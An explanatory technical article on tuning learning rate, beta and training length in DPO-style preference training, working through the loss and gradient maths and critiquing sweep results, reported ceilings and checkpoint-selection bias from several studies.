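# Learning-Rate, Beta and Training-Length Sweeps in Direct Alignment Training

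## Direct alignment training, its three main settings and what a sweep can show

Direct alignment trains a language model on judgments, made by people or other language models, about which of two answers is better. The training pushes the model towards the preferred answers. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers.

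In the older method for this last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judges' verdicts, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the language model itself can replace both steps. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is the best known of a family called direct alignment algorithms, which Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compare in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

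Developers have to choose a few settings before direct alignment training starts. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that some choices left a model worse than it was before preference training. So when scores stop rising, the method may have reached its limit, or the settings may be poorly chosen.

### The DPO loss

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. For example, the prompt might be a forum post, the chosen answer a summary that catches its main point, and the rejected answer a summary that misses it. Training starts from the supervised model. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, is the baseline against which the loss measures all change.

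A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. For a long answer this is a tiny number, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, whose unit is the nat. One extra nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model. The margin Δ is then how much training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one:

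Δ = [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

The DPO loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (beta) is a constant that the developer sets. The two models are identical at the start of training, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, whatever beta is.

Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −42 to −45. The margin is 2 + 3 = 5 nats. With beta at 0.1, βΔ is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622 and the loss is 0.474. With beta at 0.5, βΔ is 2.5, σ(2.5) is 0.924 and the loss is 0.079. The model has changed by the same amount in both cases, but most of the initial loss remains at beta 0.1 and little of it at 0.5. To reach a loss of 0.079 at beta 0.1, the margin would have to grow to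 25 nats.

The loss depends only on the difference Δ. If the chosen answer had become less likely by 2 nats and the rejected one by 7, Δ would still be 5 and the loss would be the same. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the probabilities of both answers often fall in real training, with the rejected answer's falling further. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the chosen answer.

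### Beta, the learning rate and the number of epochs

Beta comes from the older reinforcement learning objective, which rewards good answers and charges for drifting away from the reference model. The measure of drift is the KL divergence: draw many answers from the trained model, compute log π − log π_ref for each, and take the average. It is zero when the two models are identical. The objective is the average reward minus beta times this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

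π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β)

A high beta keeps the model close to the reference model, and the effect can be strong. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 1 percent, and that answer's reward is one point higher than every other answer's. The ideal model then gives that answer a probability of 2.7 percent at beta 1 and 99.6 percent at beta 0.1.

DPO assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another is σ of the difference in their rewards, and it uses βΔ as that difference, where Δ is the margin. If judges prefer the chosen answer 90 percent of the time, the ideal βΔ is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the ideal margin is about 22 nats at beta 0.1 and 4.4 nats at beta 0.5.

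Practical guides disagree about whether higher or lower beta keeps the model closer to the reference. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a documentation page for developers, describes higher values as more conservative, which agrees with the formula. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says lower values keep the model near the reference. According to the formula, higher beta keeps the model closer once training has fully minimized the loss. A short run can look different because beta also multiplies the gradient of the loss.

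After each batch of pairs, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A rate that is too low leaves the model close to the reference at the end of the run, while one that is too high makes the updates overshoot and can damage what the model learned earlier. Preference training needs a lower rate than supervised fine-tuning, and Hugging Face recommends trying rates 5 to 20 times smaller. Lambert recalls that after DPO came out in May 2023, popular models did not begin to use it until the community had worked out the right data and what turned out to be "surprisingly low learning rates".

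An epoch is one full pass through the training pairs. The number of epochs sets how often the model trains on each pair, but the number of updates also depends on the batch size. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), one epoch on 9,000 pairs in batches of 32 comes to about 281 updates, and one epoch on 7,000 pairs in batches of 8 comes to 875. Training length matters for beta too. The loss on a single pair never quite reaches zero, so with more passes over the same pairs the margin can keep growing well after the model has stopped learning anything general from them.

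By default, the original DPO paper used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and the RMSprop optimizer, with a learning rate that warmed up to 1e-6 over 150 steps. For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues raised beta to 0.5. They had hardly tuned any of these settings. They wrote that they "did not meaningfully tune" beta in the summarization test, and they thought the results might understate what DPO could do.

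Recent work uses a wide range of values, some far from those above. A learning rate of 5e-7 is common. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) pairs it with a beta of 0.1 and two epochs, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same learning rate and beta with three epochs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* uses a learning rate a hundred times higher, 5e-5, with a beta of 0.3. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a learning rate of 1e-6 to 1e-5 and a beta of 0.1.

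Beta varies even more. Mahadik and colleagues ran a grid from 0.01 to 0.04 on all their models, whereas *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the recipe of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-DPO, with a beta of 5.0. Differences in the loss can account for some of this spread, so two betas are comparable only when the rest of the loss is the same. For instance, the runs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) use a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. This makes the margin far smaller, so beta has to be far larger to give the same βΔ.

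### Sweeps, grids and grid edges

With a spread that wide, copying someone else's numbers is risky, so developers usually run a sweep, which is a set of training runs that differ only in one or more chosen settings. They score each run and keep the best. For chat models, the score is often a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer. In Rafailov and colleagues' work, DPO summaries had a win rate of about 61 percent against human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

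In a grid sweep, the developer lists a few values for each setting and runs every combination. The lowest and highest values of each setting are the grid edges. If the best result is at an edge, the search was probably too narrow, according to Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*. For DPO, Mahadik and colleagues likewise advise extending the range before treating such a result as an optimum.

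Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to recognize paraphrases. Their best learning rate, 5e-6, was the smallest they tried, so their sweep does not show whether 1e-6 would have done better. Accuracy hardly differed between the rates they tried, so they probably lost little by not going lower.

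Feng and Yang varied one setting at a time. They held beta at 0.2 while they tried learning rates, then held the best learning rate fixed while they tried betas. This is cheap, and it works when the two settings act independently. When they interact, it can go wrong, as in this table of invented win rates, in percent:

| Learning rate | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
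| 1e-6 | 51 | 55 | 53 |
| 5e-6 | 44 | 50 | 62 |

A developer who starts from the customary beta of 0.1 goes down the middle column, sees 52, 55 and 50, and picks 1e-6. Going along that row gives 51, 55 and 53, so beta stays at 0.1. The search ends at 55 percent after five runs, and it looks convincing, because the score drops in every direction the developer tried. The best cell, at 62, needs both settings to change at once. A joint sweep of all nine cells finds it, and also shows that it lies in a corner of the grid, so that something better may lie further out. (Had the developer happened to start from a beta of 0.5, the cheap search would have found it too.)

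A joint sweep of beta and learning rate takes many runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six betas with four learning rates, which is at least 24 runs for each method in each scenario. Every sweep also keeps some settings fixed, and Google warns that the conclusions may not hold for other values of those settings. For example, the results of a beta sweep at one learning rate may not hold at other learning rates, and the results of a joint sweep over one epoch may not hold for other training lengths.

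The score can also shift a little with the seed, a number that fixes the randomness of a run. A gap between two cells is meaningful only if it is larger than the gap between two seeds of the same cell. Many sweeps, including the large one by Mahadik and colleagues, use one seed per cell.

### Why scores stop rising

When every run in a sweep ends near the same score, the apparent ceiling can have several causes.

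A performance ceiling may come from the wrong settings, in which case it is a configuration limit that better values would remove. ORPO and ASFT, two direct alignment methods, originally had no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to both losses, defined so that a value of 1 gives back the original alignment term, and then tuned it. Both methods improved, so part of their apparent weakness came from the lack of a tunable beta.

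An objective limit comes from the loss or the reference model, and it remains even if training minimizes the loss perfectly. In the example above with beta at 1, the ideal model gives the good answer a probability of 2.7 percent, and a better learning rate or more epochs would only bring the model closer to that figure. Developers sweep beta too, but beta is part of the loss, so changing it changes the limit itself.

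The model, or the part of it being trained, may be too small to represent what it is trained to do, which is called a capacity limit. Feng and Yang compared full training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After DPO, the fully trained model reached 90.05 percent accuracy and the LoRA model 88.48. A capacity limit could explain that gap, but it would not explain their supervised runs, where the largest of three LoRA versions did worst, with 85.15 percent against 86.34 for the middle one. Feng and Yang attribute that result to optimization. They think the larger version had not yet made use of its extra parameters after three epochs.

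Data limits come from too few examples, poor coverage or wrong labels. In the same study's supervised training, going from ten epochs to twenty on 28,300 examples raised accuracy only from 83.25 to about 83.9 percent, while two epochs on ten times as many examples reached 86.81 percent. Preference data have a further problem because the answers usually come from other models or from earlier versions of the model being trained. Lambert mentions this as a leading explanation for why DPO may have a lower ceiling than methods that generate fresh answers during training, and Hugging Face likewise holds that static datasets eventually "run out of signal".

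Finally, the evaluation may be at fault. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47 percent of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54 percent when also asked to consider concision. Human judges preferred them 58 percent of the time. The same DPO summaries therefore appear worse than the reinforcement-learning summaries under the first prompt and better under the second.

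A sweep can rule some of these causes in or out, but it can give stronger evidence against a ceiling than for one. If a single run exceeds the supposed ceiling by more than chance would explain, the ceiling was not a limit of the model, the data or anything else that stayed the same in that run. If a hundred runs stop below it, that supports a real limit but doesn't prove it, because the next setting might exceed it.

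## Beta swept at a fixed learning rate

A common way to tune DPO is to fix the learning rate and then try several betas. The results seem easy to interpret because, in theory, beta sets the pull towards the reference model. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual description, that lower betas make updates aggressive and higher betas make them conservative, and uses it to explain why the best beta depended on the data. When the two answers in each pair were close in quality, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a small model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent. When the answers were far apart, a higher beta tended to help.

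Beta also changes how fast the model learns. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) swept beta at a fixed learning rate and found that the model drifted furthest from the reference at a middle value. The model stayed close to the reference at very low betas, where the usual description predicts the most drift.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

The loss for one pair, −log σ(βΔ), is the same as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin Δ is

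−β × e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −βσ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that a larger margin gives a lower loss, so training pushes the margin up. The strength of the push is βσ(−βΔ), which contains beta twice.

Inside σ, beta controls how soon each pair's gradient shrinks. σ(−βΔ) is 0.5 at the start of training, when Δ is 0, and approaches 0 as the margin grows. At a margin of 50 nats, it is 0.38 if beta is 0.01, but only 0.007 if beta is 0.1. A high beta keeps the model near the reference because the pairs contribute little gradient while the margin is still small.

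The leading factor of beta scales the whole gradient weight. The weight starts at β/2, which is 0.005 at beta 0.01 and 0.05 at beta 0.1, so the run with the higher beta starts ten times as fast. By the time the margin reaches 50 nats, the order has reversed, and the weight is 0.0038 at beta 0.01 and 0.0007 at beta 0.1.

The optimizer changes the margin only through the model's weights. By the chain rule, the loss gradient with respect to the weights is −βσ(−βΔ) times the gradient of Δ, so it keeps the leading factor of beta. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same expression in the original DPO paper, though they describe beta as the parameter that controls deviation from the reference model.

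The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Its step is therefore proportional to the learning rate times beta, so sweeping beta with SGD at a fixed learning rate also varies the effective learning rate. At the start of training, halving beta has exactly the same effect as halving the learning rate.

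According to Kruzhilov's comparison, most relatives of DPO have the same factor in front of their gradients. IPO, which uses a squared loss, is an exception. Its factor is 1/β at the start of training, so lowering beta makes the first updates larger.

### A sweep that peaked in the middle

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on about 36,000 preference pairs from the public HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used LoRA, plain SGD, batches of 24 pairs and a peak learning rate of 2e-4. Only beta varied, with five seeds per value. To measure drift, Kruzhilov sampled eight answers to each of 256 validation prompts and estimated the KL divergence per token.

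At betas of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the final KL was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 nats per token. KL peaked at a beta of 0.002, and the run with the lowest beta barely moved from the reference. If beta only set the pull towards the reference, the lowest beta would have produced the largest KL and the highest beta the smallest. The run at 0.002 began more slowly than the one at 0.01 but overtook it after the third epoch in both KL and gradient size.

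All the models are identical at the first step, so if the derivation is right, the gradient divided by beta should be the same for every run. It was the same to within about 2 percent over a twentyfold range of beta. This confirms that a run's initial speed is proportional to beta, so low-beta runs start slowly. It doesn't explain why the KL peaks where it does, which depends on when the runs stop.

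### The dead zone and the peak

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model of stopping. Suppose a pair stops having any useful effect once its push falls below some small tolerance τ (tau). The tolerance stands for everything that ends learning in practice: the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Training on the pair then stops at the margin Δ* where the push equals the tolerance:

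1. Set βσ(−βΔ*) = τ.
2. Since σ(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^z), this is β / (1 + e^(βΔ*)) = τ.
3. Rearranging gives e^(βΔ*) = β/τ − 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

The margin starts at 0, so the model learns only if Δ* is positive. This requires β/τ − 1 to exceed 1, which means beta must be greater than 2τ. The push starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows, so if beta is 2τ or less, the push is already at or below the tolerance on the first step. Kruzhilov calls this range of beta the dead zone.

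Above the dead zone, raising beta has two opposing effects on Δ*. The logarithm grows, because a stronger push takes longer to fade to the tolerance, while the factor 1/β shrinks. With v = β/τ − 1, setting the derivative of Δ* with respect to beta to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so Δ* peaks at a beta of about 4.6τ.

For the HelpSteer3 runs, τ is about 6e-4, which puts the end of the dead zone at a beta of 0.0012 and the peak at about 0.0028, where Δ* is 464 nats. The table compares the formula with a denser version of the sweep, which has fewer seeds at some betas. Each run's measurements come from the epoch at which it best separated the validation pairs.

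| Beta | Δ* from the formula, τ = 6e-4 | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no learning | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no learning | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margin follows the shape the formula predicts. From beta 0.002 to 0.04 it stays between 27 and 33 percent of Δ*, while both fall by about three quarters from their peaks. The difference in height is expected, since the formula describes the limit for a single pair and the measurement averages over 1,920 validation pairs with very different margins. The fit is worse at the ends of the beta range. At beta 0.3 the measured margin is 59 percent of Δ*, and at 0.001, inside the supposed dead zone, the model still moved a fair distance. Kruzhilov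 attributes that movement partly to random variation in the updates.

Kruzhilov took τ from the same sweep, so the location of the peak isn't a prediction. Reading τ off the peak gives 5.99e-4 and fitting the whole curve gives 6.37e-4. Kruzhilov calls this agreement a check of internal consistency. Changing the learning rate would be a stronger test. The same push produces a larger step at a higher learning rate, so the tolerance should fall in proportion, and doubling the learning rate should move the peak from about 0.0028 to 0.0014. Kruzhilov also ran HelpSteer3 at a learning rate of 5e-4, but the betas were 0.00005, 0.001 and 0.1, which are too far apart to locate a peak.

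If the tolerance does scale this way, a model stuck in the dead zone is limited by its configuration. The HelpSteer3 model hardly learned at beta 0.0005, but a fivefold higher learning rate would lower the edge of the dead zone to a beta of 0.00024, so 0.0005 should then work. Someone who tried only betas below 0.001 at the original rate could easily conclude that the model had nothing to learn from the data.

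The peak also helps explain why practical guides disagree about the effect of beta. At betas above the peak, raising beta keeps the model closer to the reference, as Thinking Machines says, while at betas below it, lowering beta does, as Hugging Face says. The usual betas of 0.01 to 0.5 are all above the peak in this sweep, but the peak's position depends on the learning rate and, as the AdamW results below show, on the optimizer.

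### Why losses are not comparable across beta

Picking the beta with the lowest loss doesn't avoid these complications, because the loss depends only on βΔ, the product of beta and the margin. A margin of 100 nats at beta 0.01 and one of 50 nats at beta 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. At very low betas, the loss hardly changes. With beta at 0.001, a margin of 20 nats lowers it only from 0.693 to 0.683.

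Kruzhilov shows how much this can hide with two settings on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset. One used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-3, the other a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 5e-4, so that learning rate times beta was the same for both. These are averages over four seeds after six epochs of SGD:

| | Beta 0.01, rate 1e-3 | Beta 0.02, rate 5e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
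| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to a set of instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and are corrected for judges' preference for long answers. The two settings have nearly the same loss, but their KL differs by a factor of three. The model with the lower KL, which stayed closer to the reference, has a win rate about 14 points higher, a gap far larger than the spread between seeds.

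The losses match because the lower-beta run catches up after a slower start. The two runs have equal products of learning rate and beta, so their margins Δ initially grow at the same speed. This makes βΔ larger in the higher-beta run, and its loss falls faster. After half an epoch its loss was 0.566, against 0.573 for the other run. But its updates also shrink sooner, and the lower-beta run catches up in βΔ by reaching a much larger Δ. The losses don't always match this closely. In a similar pair of runs on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

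Both settings changed between the two columns, so the 14-point gap can't be attributed to beta alone. The gap also doesn't show that less drift is better in general, since the low-KL model may have stopped closer to the right amount of drift for this benchmark. The comparison does show that the loss can't be used to choose between betas. For this reason, Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates separately within each beta. They also found validation loss a poor guide to settings for other reasons.

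### Taking beta out of the step size

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant, so that it starts at zero for every beta:

normalized loss = (1/β) × log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

The derivative with respect to the margin is now −σ(−βΔ), without the leading factor of beta, so its magnitude starts at 1/2 for every beta. With the same stopping rule, training on a pair ends at Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which falls steadily as beta rises, without a dead zone or a peak. The normalized loss values also distinguish runs that the standard loss does not. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the normalized training losses ended at −17.5 for beta 0.01 and −9.0 for beta 0.02.

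When βΔ is close to zero, e^(−βΔ) is about 1 − βΔ, so the logarithm is about −βΔ/2 and the normalized loss is about −Δ/2. At beta zero the normalized loss is exactly −Δ/2, a straight line, so its gradient with respect to Δ is the same for every pair, however well the model already separates the two answers. (The standard loss becomes the constant log 2 in the same limit and provides no gradient.) A straight line has no minimum, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the margin grows. Kruzhilov's runs at beta zero were less stable than those at any positive beta, and Kruzhilov presents the limit as a useful endpoint, not a recommended default.

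Kruzhilov does not claim that the normalized loss leads to a better model. Multiplying a loss by a positive number and adding a constant does not move its minimum, and with SGD, a normalized run takes the same steps as a standard run whose learning rate is 1/β times as large. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates, the length-controlled win rates were 54.7 percent for the standard loss and 55.5 percent for the normalized one, a difference well within chance. A developer who remembers to retune the learning rate for each beta can get the same benefit from the standard loss.

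### How far AdamW hides the coupling

Most language model training uses AdamW, not SGD, and AdamW is largely insensitive to the scale of the gradient. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step of

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, 1e-8 by default in PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. (AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which doesn't matter here.) If beta multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both m and √v, and the step becomes

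learning rate × m / (√v + ε/β)

with m and v now computed as if beta were not there. As long as ε/β is much smaller than √v, beta has no effect on the step size. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method that AdamW modifies, lists this insensitivity among its advantages. The cancellation is exact only if ε is zero and the factor stays constant throughout training, a condition that *Unit Scaling* (2023) states in its proof. Ordinary DPO keeps beta constant. The method of Wu and colleagues recalculates beta for every batch, so there AdamW can't fully cancel it, and batches with a higher beta count for more.

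The coupling reappears when beta is so small that ε/β becomes comparable to √v. Kruzhilov estimated the beta at which AdamW's step falls to half its normal size. At the start of training, this threshold was about 6.5e-7 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1e-5 for Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. As gradients grow during training, the threshold drops by a factor of ten or more. Clipping the gradients or choosing a larger ε raises it. Betas between 0.01 and 0.2 are thousands of times above these thresholds, which is presumably why few people have noticed the problem.

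A sweep with AdamW on UltraFeedback shows the same slowdown at the bottom of the range. At betas of 1e-8, 7e-7 and 1e-6, the model stayed close to the reference for six epochs, while at 1e-3 it clearly learned. The threshold explains the result at 1e-8 well, but the result at 1e-6 less well. By Kruzhilov's estimate, the run at 1e-6 should have begun with steps about 60 percent of full size and soon recovered. The mismatch may arise because the estimate uses a root-mean-square over all weights, which a few large gradients dominate. AdamW would then slow the typical weight more than the estimate suggests.

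With AdamW at ordinary betas, the factor in front of the gradient has little effect, but the beta inside σ still matters and interacts with the learning rate. In a short run at a low learning rate, the margin may stay too small for the gradient to shrink, in which case several low betas will give nearly the same model, though the same betas can give quite different models at a higher learning rate. All of Kruzhilov's runs used LoRA on models of at most 4 billion parameters, so it is an open question how large these effects are in full training of bigger models.

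### Abrupt changes in *The Viscosity of Logic*

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports sudden gains and losses of ability as beta changes, rather than a smooth peak. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1, then tested them on 14 short questions by comparing the log-probability of a right answer with that of a wrong one. A positive score means the model favours the right answer.

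Mistral-7B's average score on the three logic questions was negative at both ends of the sweep and positive only in a narrow band:

| Beta | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic score | −0.40 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.38 |

Pollanen compares this to a phase transition in physics. LLaMA-2's logic score stayed negative throughout, and Qwen's changed smoothly.

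Every run in the main sweep used AdamW at a learning rate of 5e-5 for 200 steps, with batches of four pairs, regardless of beta. For LLaMA-2, Pollanen also tested three learning rates from 1e-5 to 2e-4 at each of three betas, and the logic score stayed negative in all nine runs. But these runs had one seed each, and LLaMA-2 is not the model that showed the sudden change. A further scan of Mistral-7B at 2e-4 found a jump between betas of 0.009 and 0.010, close to the original band. This somewhat supports a real effect of beta, though the scan also used half as many steps and different logic questions.

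The band may therefore depend on the coupling of beta and learning rate. It may mark the betas at which 200 steps at 5e-5 happen to move Mistral-7B a suitable distance, in which case another learning rate would shift the band. Low betas probably don't have this effect simply by shrinking the steps, because AdamW should cancel most of the factor at 0.0005 and above if Kruzhilov's thresholds are roughly right for these models. Beta could still affect the distance through the fading of the push. Pollanen didn't measure KL, so the results don't show how far each model had moved. Running the Mistral sweep at several learning rates would settle this by showing whether the band stays near 0.01, as it should if it depends on beta alone, or shifts with the learning rate.

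Pollanen describes a higher beta as stronger "alignment pressure", but the effect may run in the opposite direction. The preference margin in the Mistral sweep rose from 1.4 at the lowest beta to 8.3 at the highest, but Pollanen doesn't specify whether this margin is Δ or βΔ, which training software often logs. If it is Δ, the models separated the answers more at high beta. If it is βΔ, then Δ fell from 2,800 to 83 nats as beta rose, and the lowest beta changed the model most.

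Chance is a simpler possible explanation for the band. The main sweep has one seed per beta, and its highest logic score is 0.16. The variance Pollanen reports across five seeds at beta 0.006 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13. Pollanen also trained five seeds at beta 0.01 for another test. Their average logic score was +0.29, compared with +0.04 in the main sweep, and their average resistance to flattery was −0.75, compared with +1.25. The +0.29 average supports a positive logic score at beta 0.01, but without similar averages for betas outside the band, it is hard to tell how sharp the band's edges are, or whether it has any.

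In the other test, five models trained for 200 steps at beta 0.01 scored +0.29 on logic, while five trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12. Pollanen concludes that training at high beta does lasting damage. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and the extra 200 steps could have lowered the score at any beta. A third group, trained for 400 steps at 0.01, would separate the two explanations.

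## A reasoning model whose ceiling moved when the learning rate was retuned

A DPO run at a high beta may score poorly because beta is too high or because the learning rate doesn't suit that beta. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, had to distinguish between these causes while training a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Their runs at higher betas seemed to have a lower performance ceiling, so they swept the learning rate to find out whether that ceiling was inherent to those betas.

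Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a stronger one. Developers who distil reasoning usually discard the stronger model's wrong solutions, but this training used them in its second stage. The model first learned from correct solutions by supervised fine-tuning, then trained for one epoch on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Xu and colleagues call the two stages together reinforcement distillation, although the model generates no new answers during training.

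They trained with AdamW and scored checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the scores, unlike win rates, don't depend on a judge's preferences.

### Three runs with equal products

Xu and colleagues kept the product of beta and learning rate constant so that their runs would start with the same step size. They later tuned the learning rate separately at the two lower betas. The table gives the best MATH-500 score of any checkpoint.

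| Beta | Learning rate with equal products | Peak | Peak after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1e-6 | about 80.9%, then collapse | about 82.3% |
| 0.01 | 1e-7 | about 80.3% | about 81.2% |
| 0.1 | 1e-8 | about 78.3% | no retuning |

Before the retuning, the lowest beta reached the highest peak score but was unstable, and each higher beta peaked at a lower score. These peaks suggest a trade-off and could be read as a limit set by the training objective, in which a stronger pull towards the reference model stops the model from improving.

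But equal products of beta and learning rate match the initial steps only under SGD, and these runs used AdamW, where the step size depends almost entirely on the learning rate. Kingma and Ba show in *Adam* that one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Over a thousand steps, a weight can move about 1e-3 at a learning rate of 1e-6, but only about 1e-5 at a rate of 1e-8. The run at beta 0.1 therefore took steps about a hundred times smaller than the run at beta 0.001.

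Under AdamW, the margin Δ initially grows in proportion to the learning rate. Because the product of learning rate and beta is the same in all three runs, βΔ, and with it the loss, should change at about the same pace in each, at least early on. But the models will be very different at the same loss. When βΔ reaches 1, the margin is 1,000 nats at beta 0.001, 100 nats at 0.01 and 10 nats at 0.1. For solutions of 5,000 tokens, that is 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002 nats per token.

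So the model at beta 0.1 may have scored lowest because it had barely changed. Its learning rate was fifty times lower than the usual 5e-7 for that beta, which could explain that, but so could the stronger pull towards the reference model. Each beta came with its own learning rate, so these three runs can't separate the two explanations.

### What the retuning changed

Retuning the learning rate raised the peak by about 1.4 points at beta 0.001 and 0.9 points at beta 0.01. The data, model size and loss at each beta stayed the same. If the gains are real, each earlier ceiling was partly due to the training configuration.

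Beta 0.1 was tested at only one learning rate, a very low one, so its 78.3 percent shows little about how well that beta can perform. The four-point gap between this result and the best retuned run is between an untuned setting and a tuned one.

The gap between the two lower betas is more informative, because both had their learning rates tuned. It grew from about 0.6 points with equal products to about 1.1 points after retuning. If a badly chosen learning rate had been the only thing holding back beta 0.01, tuning should have narrowed the gap. This is some evidence that the higher beta imposes a lower ceiling, but 1.1 points on MATH-500 is only five or six problems.

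With one answer to each of 500 problems and a true accuracy of 81 percent, the standard error of a score is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500), or about 1.75 points. This overstates the uncertainty of a comparison, because both models are tested on the same problems and a hard set lowers both scores. Sampling several answers per problem reduces the uncertainty further by averaging out the randomness in generation. A real difference of one point is therefore detectable, but detecting it takes more care than comparing the peaks of two curves.

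### The bias in choosing a peak

A peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so on average it is too high. Suppose a run has ten equally good checkpoints, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On average, the best of the ten will look about 0.9 points better than it is. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect on public leaderboards, where noise partly determines which model ranks first. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that also has 500 tasks, they estimate that the top score of 79.2 percent is about 0.9 points too high.

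The effect is much larger on small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, reports that checkpoints that peaked on a set of 36 questions scored 7 to 11 points lower on 500 samples. The differences between neighbouring checkpoints that had guided the choice of checkpoint were smaller than the noise.

The bias probably differs between runs, which makes comparisons between them less fair. A run whose scores swing widely has more chances of a lucky high, and scores are likely to swing more at a low beta and a high learning rate than in a run whose model barely changes. Retuning adds to the problem because the retuned peak is the best checkpoint from several runs, while the earlier peak came from a single run. The retuned peak would therefore tend to be higher even if the learning rate made no difference, and this may account for some of the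 1.4-point gain at beta 0.001.

Xu and colleagues later re-evaluated their best DPO configuration with more samples and a different evaluation framework. It scored 81.3 ± 0.2 percent on MATH-500, about a point below the sweep's peak of 82.3 percent. The drop is nearly as large as the gap between the two betas. Selection bias could explain the drop, but so could the change of framework, which might have lowered the scores at both betas without changing the gap between them.

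The ±0.2 also understates the real uncertainty. It is far too small to account for the choice of 500 problems, and it doesn't cover the choice of checkpoint. MATH-500 was used both to choose the checkpoint and to score it, so the checkpoint may happen to suit these particular problems. Drawing new samples removes the luck in the original answers but doesn't rule this out.

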